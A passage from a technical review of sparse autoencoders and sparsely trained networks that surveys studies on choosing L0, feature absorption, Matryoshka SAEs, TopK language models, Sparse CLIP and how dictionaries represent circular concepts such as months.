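### When L0 does not match the number of features

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, at least most of the time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that much weaker relations between features also distort the dictionary if L0 is too low. Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active units recovered all five features.

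Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active units. It moved away from that solution, and the units for the other four features each took on a small component of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, that component was negative. The researchers suggest that a unit for French poetry might acquire a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. The units did not mix features that were uncorrelated.

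A case with one active unit per input shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose half of all inputs contain only feature A and half contain A and B, all at strength 1. A unit that points along A reconstructs the first half exactly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the second half, which averages 0.5 over all inputs. A unit that points halfway between A and B reconstructs the second half exactly and leaves an error of 0.5 on the first, which averages 0.25. An SAE with two units, one for A and one for the combination, has no error, and is another example of absorption.

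Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error when $k$ is too small. The proof doesn't quite match their experiments, though. It implies that if a feature sometimes occurs with a unit's own feature but is left out of the $k$ active units, the unit mixes in a positive amount of it, however the two features are correlated. The experiments found no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for negatively correlated ones. The difference may arise because the proof covers SAEs without offsets, and an offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature.

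A larger experiment used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned the correct dictionary when its L0 was also 11. At an L0 of 18, some units mixed features but many were still correct, while at 5 the mixing affected every unit. Yet the trained SAE's mean squared error at 5 was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. Researchers who compared the two by reconstruction error at equal L0, as most studies do, would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary. Mixing features could also explain part of top-k's reconstruction advantage over L1, though nobody has shown that it does.

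The result also depends on whether L0 starts above or below the right value. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still ended with many wrong ones. The k-annealing in CSRv2 lowers $k$ during training, which is the safer direction, but its final $k$ may still be too small.

**Detecting a wrong L0.** In a real model nobody knows the true L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a sign of mixing that needs no labels, the average similarity between dictionary directions:

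$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

If many units take on part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Two otherwise perpendicular directions that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.09. In the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. This was still roughly true when 50 features overlapped because they had to fit into 40 dimensions. For an SAE with only 25 units, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. The right L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the data.

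They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 units on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many values of L0. As an independent check, they used more than 100 classification tasks in which a classifier could read only a few units. On both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and classification was best at about the same L0. Most of the public SAEs they looked at have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that these are too sparse.

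The sharp rise is more convincing than the exact optimum. On one layer of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of L0. Their estimate is also well above the L0 of 25 to 100 that gave the best first-letter units. The two tests needn't agree, because they differ in dictionary size and in how many units a classifier could use, but the gap suggests that no single L0 is right for every purpose.

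This doesn't contradict Pach and colleagues' finding that image units become more monosemantic as L0 falls, because their monosemanticity score can also rise when a unit mixes separate features into a narrow combination such as "red triangle".

On another layer of Gemma, the researchers compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. The two behaved alike at low L0, but at high L0 JumpReLU did much better on the classification tasks and its $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less. At an L0 of 750, the researchers saw signs that BatchTopK's single threshold was too low for some units and too high for others, which JumpReLU's separate thresholds can avoid. In the artificial data, JumpReLU's L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties. The Gemma comparison is one of the few direct ones that favour a soft rule, but the advantage appeared only at high L0, where few people train SAEs.

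The artificial data are simpler than a language model's activations. Their features are directions that add up, and the experimenters decide how many there are. A real activation for *cello* might contain "string instrument", "instrument", "object" and "noun". How many of these count as separate features is partly a matter of choice, and so is the true L0. The kind of artificial data also affects which rule looks best, since the two-dimensional clusters of Hindupur and colleagues exposed weaknesses of flat boundaries that additive features don't expose.

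### Board positions as known features

A game offers a middle ground, because the network is real but anyone can list the facts it should represent. OthelloGPT is a language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes on its activations can classify most squares as empty, holding the player's own piece or holding an opponent's piece. In an early comparison of sparsity rules, a researcher trained SAEs on these activations and counted how many of 180 such facts had a unit that predicted them well. A unit met this standard if, in at least 90% of random pairs of boards, it was more active on the board where the fact was true than on the one where it was false.

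| Rule | Facts with a good unit, best SAE |
|---|---|
| No sparsity | 1 |
| Penalty on the effective number of active units | 21 |
| Penalty on everything outside the k largest | 28 |
| L1 penalty | 29 |
| Top-k | 34 |
| Smoothed L0 penalty | 38 |
| Leaky rule with a variable count | 43 |
| Leaky top-k | 45 |

Leaky top-k keeps the $k$ largest values unchanged and shrinks the others so that none exceeds a small limit, which was 0.5 in the best run. Since the others don't become zero, this isn't hard sparsity in the sense used here. Its advantage may come from avoiding dead units. Plain top-k had 15% dead units in its best run, and the leaky version had none.

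The evidence is weak because the researcher chose the settings largely by intuition, evaluated only the more promising SAEs, and reported the best result for each rule without matching L0. An earlier run with the same L1 penalty found 33 good units instead of 29, so plain top-k's lead is within the variation between runs. Leaky top-k has a larger lead, but even its best SAE had good units for only a quarter of the facts, while linear probes could recover nearly all of them.

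### Hierarchical dictionaries as a remedy

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove the incentive for absorption. The training loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the reconstruction errors from a small initial part of the dictionary and from larger and larger parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m' \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_{m'}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

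where $\hat{x}_{m'}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m'$ units, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes and the last term is the usual one for dead units. Suppose the "starts with S" unit is in the small initial part and the *short* unit is not. If the general unit were silent on *short*, the smallest reconstruction would lack the "starts with S" direction and its error would rise. Absorption still saves an active unit, but it now has a cost.

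In a toy model where features form a tree, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the general features and kept their units active when more specific features were present. Bussmann and colleagues also followed a unit for female words through SAEs of increasing size, trained on a small language model of children's stories. The unit was active on *she*, *girl* and names such as *Lily* in an SAE with 300 units, but was no longer active on *Lily* in one with 1,000, where *Lily* had its own unit. On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active units, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones but slightly worse reconstruction.

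This is strong evidence that the training objective matters, but the remedy protects a general unit only from specific units that come later in the dictionary. In the comparison with SoftSAE described earlier, the Matryoshka SAE lost its advantage at a target of 320 active units, where it had the most absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that useful features don't necessarily reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity, and that the extra reconstructions take more computation.

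Protecting general units may also come at the expense of specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a family of related features in which each member is the sum of a shared direction and a perpendicular detail of length $\alpha$. If $c$ members are present, an SAE can use $c$ specific units and reconstruct the input exactly, or use one general unit and lose the details, which adds $\alpha^2 c$ to the error. When each active unit costs $\lambda$, the general unit alone is cheaper if

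$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}.$$

(They also call this outcome absorption, but here the general unit replaces the specific ones.) With two members present and $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 1. In a Matryoshka SAE whose first unit already represents the shared direction, all that remains is whether to give each detail its own unit, so the threshold falls to $\alpha^2$, or 0.5. At a penalty of 0.7, the ordinary SAE would keep both specific units, while the Matryoshka SAE would drop both details. Different members of the family would then have identical codes, which would still show that they are related but no longer distinguish them.

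The argument for the Matryoshka threshold is heuristic, although Zhang and colleagues report that simulations confirmed the downward shift. For ordinary top-k SAEs trained on artificial data, the switch to the general unit came within one active unit of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a general unit alongside units for the details. Their evidence from a language model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Their preregistered measure depended mainly on the size of the family, so they developed another on part of the data. The new measure held up on word families they had set aside, with rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers, but it describes the geometry of the dictionary and doesn't show which units are active on a given word.

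## Networks trained with sparse activations from the start

An SAE is fitted to a network that has already been trained with dense activations, and the network never computes with the SAE's code. If the code has no unit for a concept, the SAE may have failed to recover it, or the network may not represent it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by building sparsity into the network itself. Later layers then receive only the values that the sparsity rule keeps, and training can adapt every weight to that limit.

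*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes the ParityTransformer, a network with a sparse code in front of every MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The code is the MLP's only input, so it must contain every feature the MLP uses. This guarantee does not cover the attention heads, which still read dense vectors. It also does not ensure that people can name the units; researchers have to test that separately.

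### Language models with 64 active units

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, applied top-k to the vector that each layer passes to the next. They used vectors of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and kept the 64 largest, which is about 6% or 3% of them. The last two layers stayed dense. In an eight-layer model, making those two layers sparse as well raised perplexity from 16.1 to 19.4. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token. A value of 16 corresponds to an even choice among 16 tokens.)

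Training starts out dense and becomes sparse gradually:

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{TopK}(f(x)).$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU. The $k$ largest values always pass through in full, and the others pass at a fraction $\alpha$ of their size. This fraction falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. (The k-annealing in CSRv2 lowers the count instead.)

The table compares these models with dense ones of the same width and depth, trained on the same 20 billion tokens. ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests on which guessing scores about 25%.

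| Vector length | Layers | Perplexity, dense | Perplexity, top-k | ARC-Easy, dense / top-k (%) | HellaSwag, dense / top-k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 50.0 / 30.9 | 28.8 / 26.6 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 56.3 / 30.5 | 32.1 / 26.0 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 58.1 / 33.7 | 32.8 / 26.8 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 64.1 / 32.6 | 37.5 / 27.9 |

On ARC-Easy, the top-k models beat guessing by less than half as much as the dense models did. The two kinds of model scored about the same mainly on tests such as Winogrande, where both got about 50%, roughly what guessing would get. These results don't support Takahashi and colleagues' description of the accuracies as largely on par. At both widths, a top-k model with 24 layers also had higher perplexity than a dense model with eight.

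Doubling the width of the 24-layer top-k model gives it about the same perplexity as the narrower dense model (11.63 and 11.76), but its ARC-Easy score is still 24 points lower. The sparsity constraint may therefore harm performance more on unfamiliar material than on text like the training data. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles also suggests this, since it rose from 21.0 to 71.2 in the smallest model.

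The small number of active units is not the main cause of the higher perplexity. In the smallest model, raising $k$ from 8 to 64 lowered perplexity from 18.75 to 16.13, but raising it further to 512 lowered it only to 15.81. More than three quarters of the gap at $k = 64$ thus remains when half of the units can be active. One possible reason is that ReLU, if they used it, removes the negative values at every layer. (The accuracies reported for different values of $k$ are unusable, because the row for $k = 128$ repeats the dense model's scores exactly.)

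To measure how selective a unit is, Takahashi and colleagues computed its average activation on each token in the vocabulary, scaled these averages to add up to one, and took their entropy. In 24-layer models, the dense units had entropies of roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers and the top-k units 6 to 7. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 9.4 corresponds to even activity over about 12,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670. The top-k units are much more selective, but 670 tokens is still a lot for one concept. Part of the drop is automatic, because setting weak activations to zero lowers the entropy even if the strong ones stay the same.

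A second measure, semantic entropy, is computed from the cosine similarities between the embeddings of tokens that strongly activate a unit. It is low when these similarities are concentrated in a narrow range. Top-k units scored 3.0 to 3.7 and dense units 4.3 to 4.4. But the score doesn't depend on whether the similarities are high, so a unit whose tokens were all equally unrelated would score as well as one whose tokens were all synonyms.

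**Steering.** They then picked units with low semantic entropy, named them by hand, and added a constant to one unit while the model continued "Once upon a time". Raising a "science" unit produced a story about scientists. Raising a "number" unit produced little except strings of number words. These examples show that single units can influence the output, but the researchers reported no success rate and did not steer a dense model or an SAE for comparison, so their claim that the units are about as interpretable as an SAE's is untested.

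Top-k gives the coordinates a special role that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Rotating the space would change which values are kept, and adjusting the surrounding weights couldn't compensate for that. Takahashi and colleagues tracked one coordinate that responded to the word *work* only in the lower layers early in training, and in nearly all layers later.

### Two experiments on children's stories

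*Training for Interpretability*, an essay reporting one person's experiments, compares hard and soft constraints in a language model with about 30 million parameters. The training text was TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by larger language models. The author scored each unit's polysemanticity by the entropy of its activity across categories of context, so a lower score means a more specialised unit.

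Keeping only the strongest 10% of units lowered the polysemanticity score by about 30% and raised perplexity from 19.8 to 20.5, or 3.5%. An L1 penalty lowered the score by only about 5% and raised perplexity by three points, but it left about 60% of units active, compared with about 85% in the unconstrained model. Because the hard and soft rules produced such different levels of sparsity, these results don't establish which would do better at equal sparsity.

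The author also inspected 20 units from each model by hand and judged nine of the top-k units monosemantic, compared with five of the unconstrained ones. This difference could easily be due to chance. Each setting had only one training run, and about 35% of the top-k units never became active on the validation data. So this is weak evidence that top-k helps, and even weaker evidence that it beats L1.

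More surprisingly, a different penalty reduced the correlations between units' activations by about 40% but raised the polysemanticity score by about 15%. The author points out that two units can be independent of each other while each responds to its own arbitrary mixture of concepts.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran a better controlled test on the same stories. They applied top-k inside the MLPs of a five-layer model and left the vectors between layers dense. They trained 35 models with the same random seed, combining each of seven MLP widths with a $k$ of 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. The main model has 8,192 units in each MLP, and eight of them are active on each token.

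A language model scored each unit by describing the contexts that activated it most, then using the description to predict whether the unit was active in 20 other contexts. Guessing would score 0.5. The average over 100 units was 0.866 for the top-k model and 0.667 for a dense model with the same number of units. A narrower dense model that predicted text as well as the top-k model scored 0.605. The comparison at equal width is good evidence that the limit on active units raised the score, since the two models differed in nothing else. The size of the gain is less certain because a top-k unit is active on only about one token in a thousand. Ordinary inactive contexts will rarely resemble its active ones, so a description that is too broad can still score well.

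The model needed eight times as many MLP units as the dense model with the same loss. Across the 35 models, loss followed roughly

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the MLP's width as a multiple of 256 and $K$ is the number of active units. By this formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. The formula accounts for about 94% of the variation in loss across the 35 models.

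Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 units to imitate one of the sparse ones. Each dense unit drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse units. One dense unit combined sparse units for body parts, for verbs after *they* and for expressions of time. Sparse units that were often active together tended to share dense units. These results support the superposition account of polysemanticity with evidence from a model that learned its own features from text.

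### Whether an SAE can recover a sparse network's units

In *Training for Interpretability*, SAEs trained on the top-k model's activations needed fewer active units but had a larger reconstruction error. The author suspects that top-k made the activations sparse without untangling the underlying features. The scale of the activations could also have contributed to the larger error, because mean squared error grows with scale.

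Korznikov and colleagues could test directly whether an SAE recovers the true directions, because a sparse MLP's output is a sum of known directions, one for each active unit. They trained a top-k SAE on these outputs with the correct number of units and the correct $k$. The average cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary was only 0.465. Other values of $k$ and other sparsity rules, including BatchTopK, reached at most 0.469.

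A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. Its advantage persisted when its selection rule differed from the network's. An SAE can rebuild activations from directions other than those the network used, even when the activations are sparse sums. Some of the apparent damage to semantic structure in an SAE's code may come from this failure to recover the network's directions.

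Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's code with SAEs trained on dense networks of similar loss. The code showed almost no feature absorption and did slightly better when a classifier could read only a few units (0.802 against 0.786 for a top-k SAE). Built-in sparsity also made the network's behaviour easier to control, since changing its answer on three standard tasks took fewer edits. But it made the units harder for a language model to describe. They scored 0.796, below the top-k SAE's 0.859 and the Matryoshka SAE's 0.891.

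These gains required much longer training. The ParityTransformer needed 9.4 times as many training tokens as a dense network of the same size to reach a similar loss at about 200 million parameters, and 6.7 times as many at 1.3 billion. Each training token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that their constraint reduced performance only slightly in models of up to eight billion parameters, and that the loss did not grow with scale. But they trained their company's model on labelled concepts, so the result is weak evidence of how much performance a model loses when its number of active units is fixed.

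The ParityTransformer selects units by absolute value, as AbsTopK does. Mack and colleagues found that the positive and negative ends of a unit usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they treated each end as a separate unit. An AbsTopK SAE might behave differently because it learns its dictionary, while the ParityTransformer's is fixed, but opposite signs in a code are still not reliable evidence of opposite meanings.

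### Dead units under hard and soft rules

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) combined an SAE with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They trained the two together while lowering $k$ from 500 to 50 in an SAE with 8,192 units. They used two datasets of artificial images: dSprites, which has five known factors such as shape and position, and Shapes3D, which has six. In separate runs, they replaced top-k with a growing L1 penalty.

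| Dataset | Rule | Dead units (%) | Disentanglement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Top-k, k = 50 | 34.4 | 0.142 ± 0.038 |
| dSprites | L1 | 41.7 | 0.226 ± 0.248 |
| Shapes3D | Top-k, k = 50 | 62.7 | 0.183 ± 0.094 |
| Shapes3D | L1 | 90.6 | 0.167 ± 0.072 |

The soft method was no safer than the hard one. At $k = 500$, only 1.2% and 4.8% of units had been dead. A further 100 rounds of training at $k = 50$ revived none on dSprites and few on Shapes3D, where the number of units that carried substantial information about a single factor had also fallen from 905 to 328. (For dSprites, the paper gives the same count, 1,188, for both $k = 500$ and $k = 50$.)

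The L1 codes were probably somewhat sparser than the top-k codes. Roy and colleagues report sparsity of 99.5% to 99.6% for L1 and 90% for top-k, but the 90% appears to refer to the cut from 500 units to 50. As a share of all 8,192 units, 50 active units means 99.4% sparsity. If the L1 figure is also a share of all units, the L1 codes had about 33 to 41 active units.

The disentanglement score held roughly steady while units died, which the researchers call a paradox. For each factor, the score measures how much more information the most informative number carries than the second most informative. But the researchers describe it as a measure of the VAE's ten numbers, and they counted dead units in the SAE. The VAE rebuilds images from those ten numbers, so the score and the image quality could both hold steady whatever happened to the SAE's units.

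A dead unit does not necessarily mean a lost concept, since images with five or six factors need far fewer than 8,192 units. Collapse is also not intrinsic to sparsity. Mack and colleagues lost up to 90% of units in early experiments, then eliminated dead units by standardising each unit's score.

Definitions of a dead unit also differ. Roy and colleagues counted a unit as dead if it was active on fewer than one input in a thousand, while Korznikov and colleagues used one in a million and reported that 3.5% of units were dead. The average unit in Korznikov and colleagues' main model is active on about one token in a thousand, so many working units would count as dead under Roy and colleagues' definition.

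### Sparse codes for images and captions

CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors and to keep mismatched pairs apart. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) lengthened the final vector 72-fold, to 55,296 units, and applied ReLU to it during training. Fewer than 1% of units ended up active, even though the training used no sparsity penalty and no fixed number of active units. This is probably because two non-negative vectors can have a similarity near zero only if their activity barely overlaps, so separating mismatched pairs pushes them onto different units.

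In small trials, ReLU gave better accuracy than an L1 penalty or top-k with 512 active units. Qin and colleagues suggest that the other two methods made the codes sparse too early, before the network had learned much. The trials did not match the methods on L0, and top-k had no gradual start like the one in the TopK language models.

They then trained two large models with different levels of sparsity. All scores in the table are percentages, and the last two rows count only the first search result.

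| Test | Dense | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, average of six datasets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Fine-grained classification, average of six | 80.4 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| Classifying single objects cut from pictures | 53.3 | 55.5 | 56.0 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

Classification performance remained good. By comparison, replacing a smaller CLIP model's vectors with an SAE's reconstructions lowered the two classification averages by 0.9 and 1.6 points. But the longer output layer gives the image network 14% more parameters, and Qin and colleagues do not establish whether the extra parameters or the sparsity explain the gains.

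The interpretability score is the average similarity of the images that activate a unit, much like the monosemanticity score but without weighting by activation strength. On ImageNet, the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, while two public SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521. However, the sparser model had an L0 of 344, compared with 916 for one SAE and more than 10,000 for the other. Lower L0 alone tends to raise such scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training with sparsity.

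Sparse CLIP differs more clearly from SAEs in how its units respond to images and text. Earlier work on SAEs for CLIP had found that most units responded only to images or only to text. Most Sparse CLIP units respond to both, and did so after just 1% of training. An SAE can reconstruct dog pictures and the word *dog* with separate units without being penalized, but Sparse CLIP's training penalizes this because the two codes would share no active units. Qin and colleagues could therefore name many units from the words that activated them most.

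A unit's meaning can still change during training. One unit responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham, so a coordinate may not represent the same concept throughout training.

### Which studies tested neighbours

Sparse CLIP provides the most direct evidence on semantic geometry, because its classification and search tests both look for the nearest code. Classification picks the class name whose code is closest to the image's. The sparse codes classified images as well as the dense vectors did, but they were worse at matching images with full captions, and the sparser model was worse still. Qin and colleagues suspect that the codes concentrate on a picture's main subject, whereas captions often mention several subjects. This would fit the improvement on single objects, and a loss like this is expected when a code has too few active units for an item's attributes.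 The two sparse models also differ in a training setting that scales similarities, so L0 may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

Mack and colleagues ran a narrower neighbour test. They taught a model to follow the word *deploy* with *confidential*, then searched by cosine similarity for the 100 altered documents among 12,800 clean ones. The ParityTransformer's codes did about as well as SAE codes, although precision was low for both. The test shows that searching with the codes can find documents that share a peculiarity, but not that documents with similar meanings have similar codes.

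The VAE-SAE study, *Training for Interpretability* and the work on TopK language models did not test neighbours among the sparse codes. Korznikov and colleagues tested single units and small groups of units that work together. None of the studies in this section tested clustering or analogies, so they provide much better evidence about what units respond to than about how sparse training arranges related inputs.

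## Parallelograms, clusters and continuous concepts in learned dictionaries

Two inputs with related meanings can have sparse codes that share no active units, yet the dictionary directions of those units may still reflect the relation, as they did for *cello* and *oboe* under absorption. We can therefore look for semantic geometry in an SAE's directions as well as in its codes. Unlike *cello* and *oboe*, some concepts, such as colours and dates, vary continuously. A dictionary with one direction per concept has no obvious way to represent them, so an SAE has to spread them over several units.

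### Parallelograms among directions

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the dictionary directions of Gemma-2-2B SAEs for the shapes that word analogies form. They computed the differences between pairs of directions and grouped similar differences with k-means. If *king* − *man* nearly equals *queen* − *woman*, the four points form a parallelogram and the two differences fall into the same group. If the differences are parallel but have different lengths, the points form a trapezoid.

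The search found mostly noise. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, using an early layer where many SAE units correspond to single tokens. Most of the expected parallelograms were badly distorted there too. The differences between words varied mainly with word length, which is unrelated to meaning. For instance, *Switzerland* is much longer than the other three words in *Austria, Vienna, Switzerland, Bern*, and this distorts their parallelogram.

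Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. The differences then formed much tighter groups, and the shapes came closer to parallelograms and trapezoids. This fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that analogies work better in a subspace for meaning. But Li and colleagues showed the improvement only for the model's activations, not for the SAE directions. Some tightening is also guaranteed, because the method uses the labels of the relations.

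Noise among the directions isn't necessarily a bad sign, either. In the earlier four-unit code for *king*, *man*, *woman* and *queen*, the units stood for male, female, human and royal. If their directions are perpendicular, they form no parallelogram, yet the analogy holds exactly in the codes. Suppose instead that each word has its own unit, with a direction halfway between those of its two attributes. The directions for *king* − *man* and *queen* − *woman* are then both royal minus human, apart from scale, so the dictionary contains a perfect parallelogram, but the analogy no longer holds in the codes. A search for parallelograms among the directions would therefore rank the dictionary with the worse codes higher.

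### Opposite meanings

An ordinary SAE, unlike AbsTopK, needs two units for a pair of opposite meanings. A small forum study found little sign that the directions of such units are opposite. It took 20 pairs of units with antonyms as labels from public SAEs for two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and their average cosine similarity was close to that of randomly chosen pairs. The pairs with the most opposed directions in the dictionaries mostly had unrelated labels, such as a unit for sports injuries and a unit for celestial bodies with a similarity of −0.96.

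However, two words can have a similarity near zero even when the representation encodes their opposition. Suppose that *happy* is the sum of an "emotion" direction and a "positive" direction, and that *sad* is "emotion" minus "positive". If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, *happy* and *sad* are also perpendicular, because the shared "emotion" part adds as much to their dot product as the opposed "positive" parts subtract. Their difference still points along the positive–negative axis.

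The steering results from the same study fit this explanation. The researchers changed Gemma's activations, asked it "How are you?", and had a language model judge the replies. Adding the "sad" direction produced sad replies in 8 of 20 cases, subtracting the "happy" direction did so in 2, and doing both did so in 12. This is weak evidence because there were only 20 replies per condition, and combining two directions may work better simply because it is a larger change.

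### Units that are active in the same texts

Li and colleagues found clearer structure at a larger scale. They took an SAE with about 16,000 units and an average L0 of 41 and ran it on 50,000 documents, cut into blocks of 256 tokens. For every pair of units they counted the blocks in which both were active, only one was, or neither was. The measure that worked best was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation for yes-or-no variables:

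$$\phi = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

Here $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of blocks in which each of the two units is active, and $p_{ij}$ is the share in which both are. If two units are each active in 10 of 100 blocks and both active in five, φ is 0.44. If they are both active in only one, as expected by chance, φ is 0.

They then grouped the units by which ones tended to be active together, without using their directions. With two groups, one covered mainly code and mathematics and the other ordinary English. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Units in the same group also tended to point in similar directions. The match between these groups and groups based on cosine similarity was 954 standard deviations above the match with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a unit's group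 from its direction beat one trained on random directions by 74 standard deviations.

These figures show that the match isn't due to chance, but they don't measure how close it is. With 16,000 units, even a loose relation is many standard deviations from chance. The structure is also coarse, since two units with unrelated meanings can be active in the same 256 tokens because of a shared topic or genre. Still, the match means that the dictionary keeps some information about topics even where individual codes share few units.

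The directions are also spread unevenly through the space. The variance along successive principal components, the directions of greatest spread, falls roughly as a power law. In layer 12 the exponent is −0.47, so the hundredth component has about 11% of the variance of the first. In layer 0 the exponent is −0.24, and the hundredth component has about a third of the variance of the first. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers compress information into fewer directions, but they don't test this.

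### Twelve months on a circle

Groups of directions are easiest to interpret when they represent one concept that varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) collected activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on sentences in which one thing varied, such as the temperature or the date. Temperatures lay along a line, days of the week around a circle and years along a helix. Moving an activation step by step from the average for one day to the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes. The paper calls them manifolds, a term for smooth curves and surfaces.

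A made-up example shows how sparse units can represent a circle. The twelve months are spaced 30° apart on a circle of radius one, so adjacent months have a cosine similarity of 0.87, months two steps apart have 0.50, and opposite months have −1. An SAE has four units whose directions point at February, May, August and November. A unit's score on a month is the inner product of the unit's direction and the month's vector.

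With $k = 1$, each unit is active on an arc of three months. January and March both score 0.87 on the February unit, so they get the same code. March and April activate different units, so their codes don't overlap. With $k = 2$, March has the values 0.87 on the February unit and 0.5 on the May unit, and April has 0.5 on the February unit and 0.87 on the May unit. Each unit is then active on an arc of five months. The table also includes a dictionary with one unit for every month.

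| Units | k | Vectors compared | March and April | January and March | March and September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | original | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | codes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | reconstructions | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | codes | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | reconstructions | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 12 | 1 | codes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | reconstructions | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1 |

With four units and $k = 1$, the reconstructions explain 83% of the variance, but January and March have the same code. With $k = 2$, the reconstructions are exact and every month's two nearest neighbours in the code are correct, although the similarities between more distant months are wrong. The twelve-unit dictionary also reconstructs everything exactly with one active unit, but its codes contain no information about the order of the months. That order is represented only in the dictionary's directions,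 which lie around the same circle as the months.

The month is a single concept, but it needs two active units because a circle spans a plane. An input therefore needs a $k$ larger than its number of concepts if some of those concepts have more than one dimension.

Reading one unit at a time is misleading even in the good case, with four units and $k = 2$. The February unit is most active on February, less so on January and March, and weakly active on December and April. It is one of two coordinates, and January and March differ only in which other unit is active, but a person would probably call the February unit "February" or "winter". Steering with the unit also goes wrong. Adding the February direction to the vector for May gives a point in the direction between March and April, but 1.41 from the centre, well off the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason steering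 with single SAE units often fails.

### How trained SAEs cover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In capture, one small group $S$ of units reconstructs every point of it to within some error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Bigl\|x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i\Bigr\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } x \text{ on the manifold.}$$

One possibility is that the group has no more units than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, which is two for a circle. In shattering, each unit covers its own stretch of the manifold and hardly any two are active together, as in the twelve-unit dictionary with $k = 1$. In dilution, several overlapping units cover each stretch, and there are far more units than dimensions. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which units with limited ranges jointly cover the manifold.

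They prove that capture occurs if a group of units spans the right space, the reconstruction error is small, and the dictionary's directions are different enough. For a manifold that spans $q$ dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions must be below $1/(2q-1)$. For a circle the limit is 1/3, which a dictionary with separate units for *sofa* and *couch* would exceed. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one.

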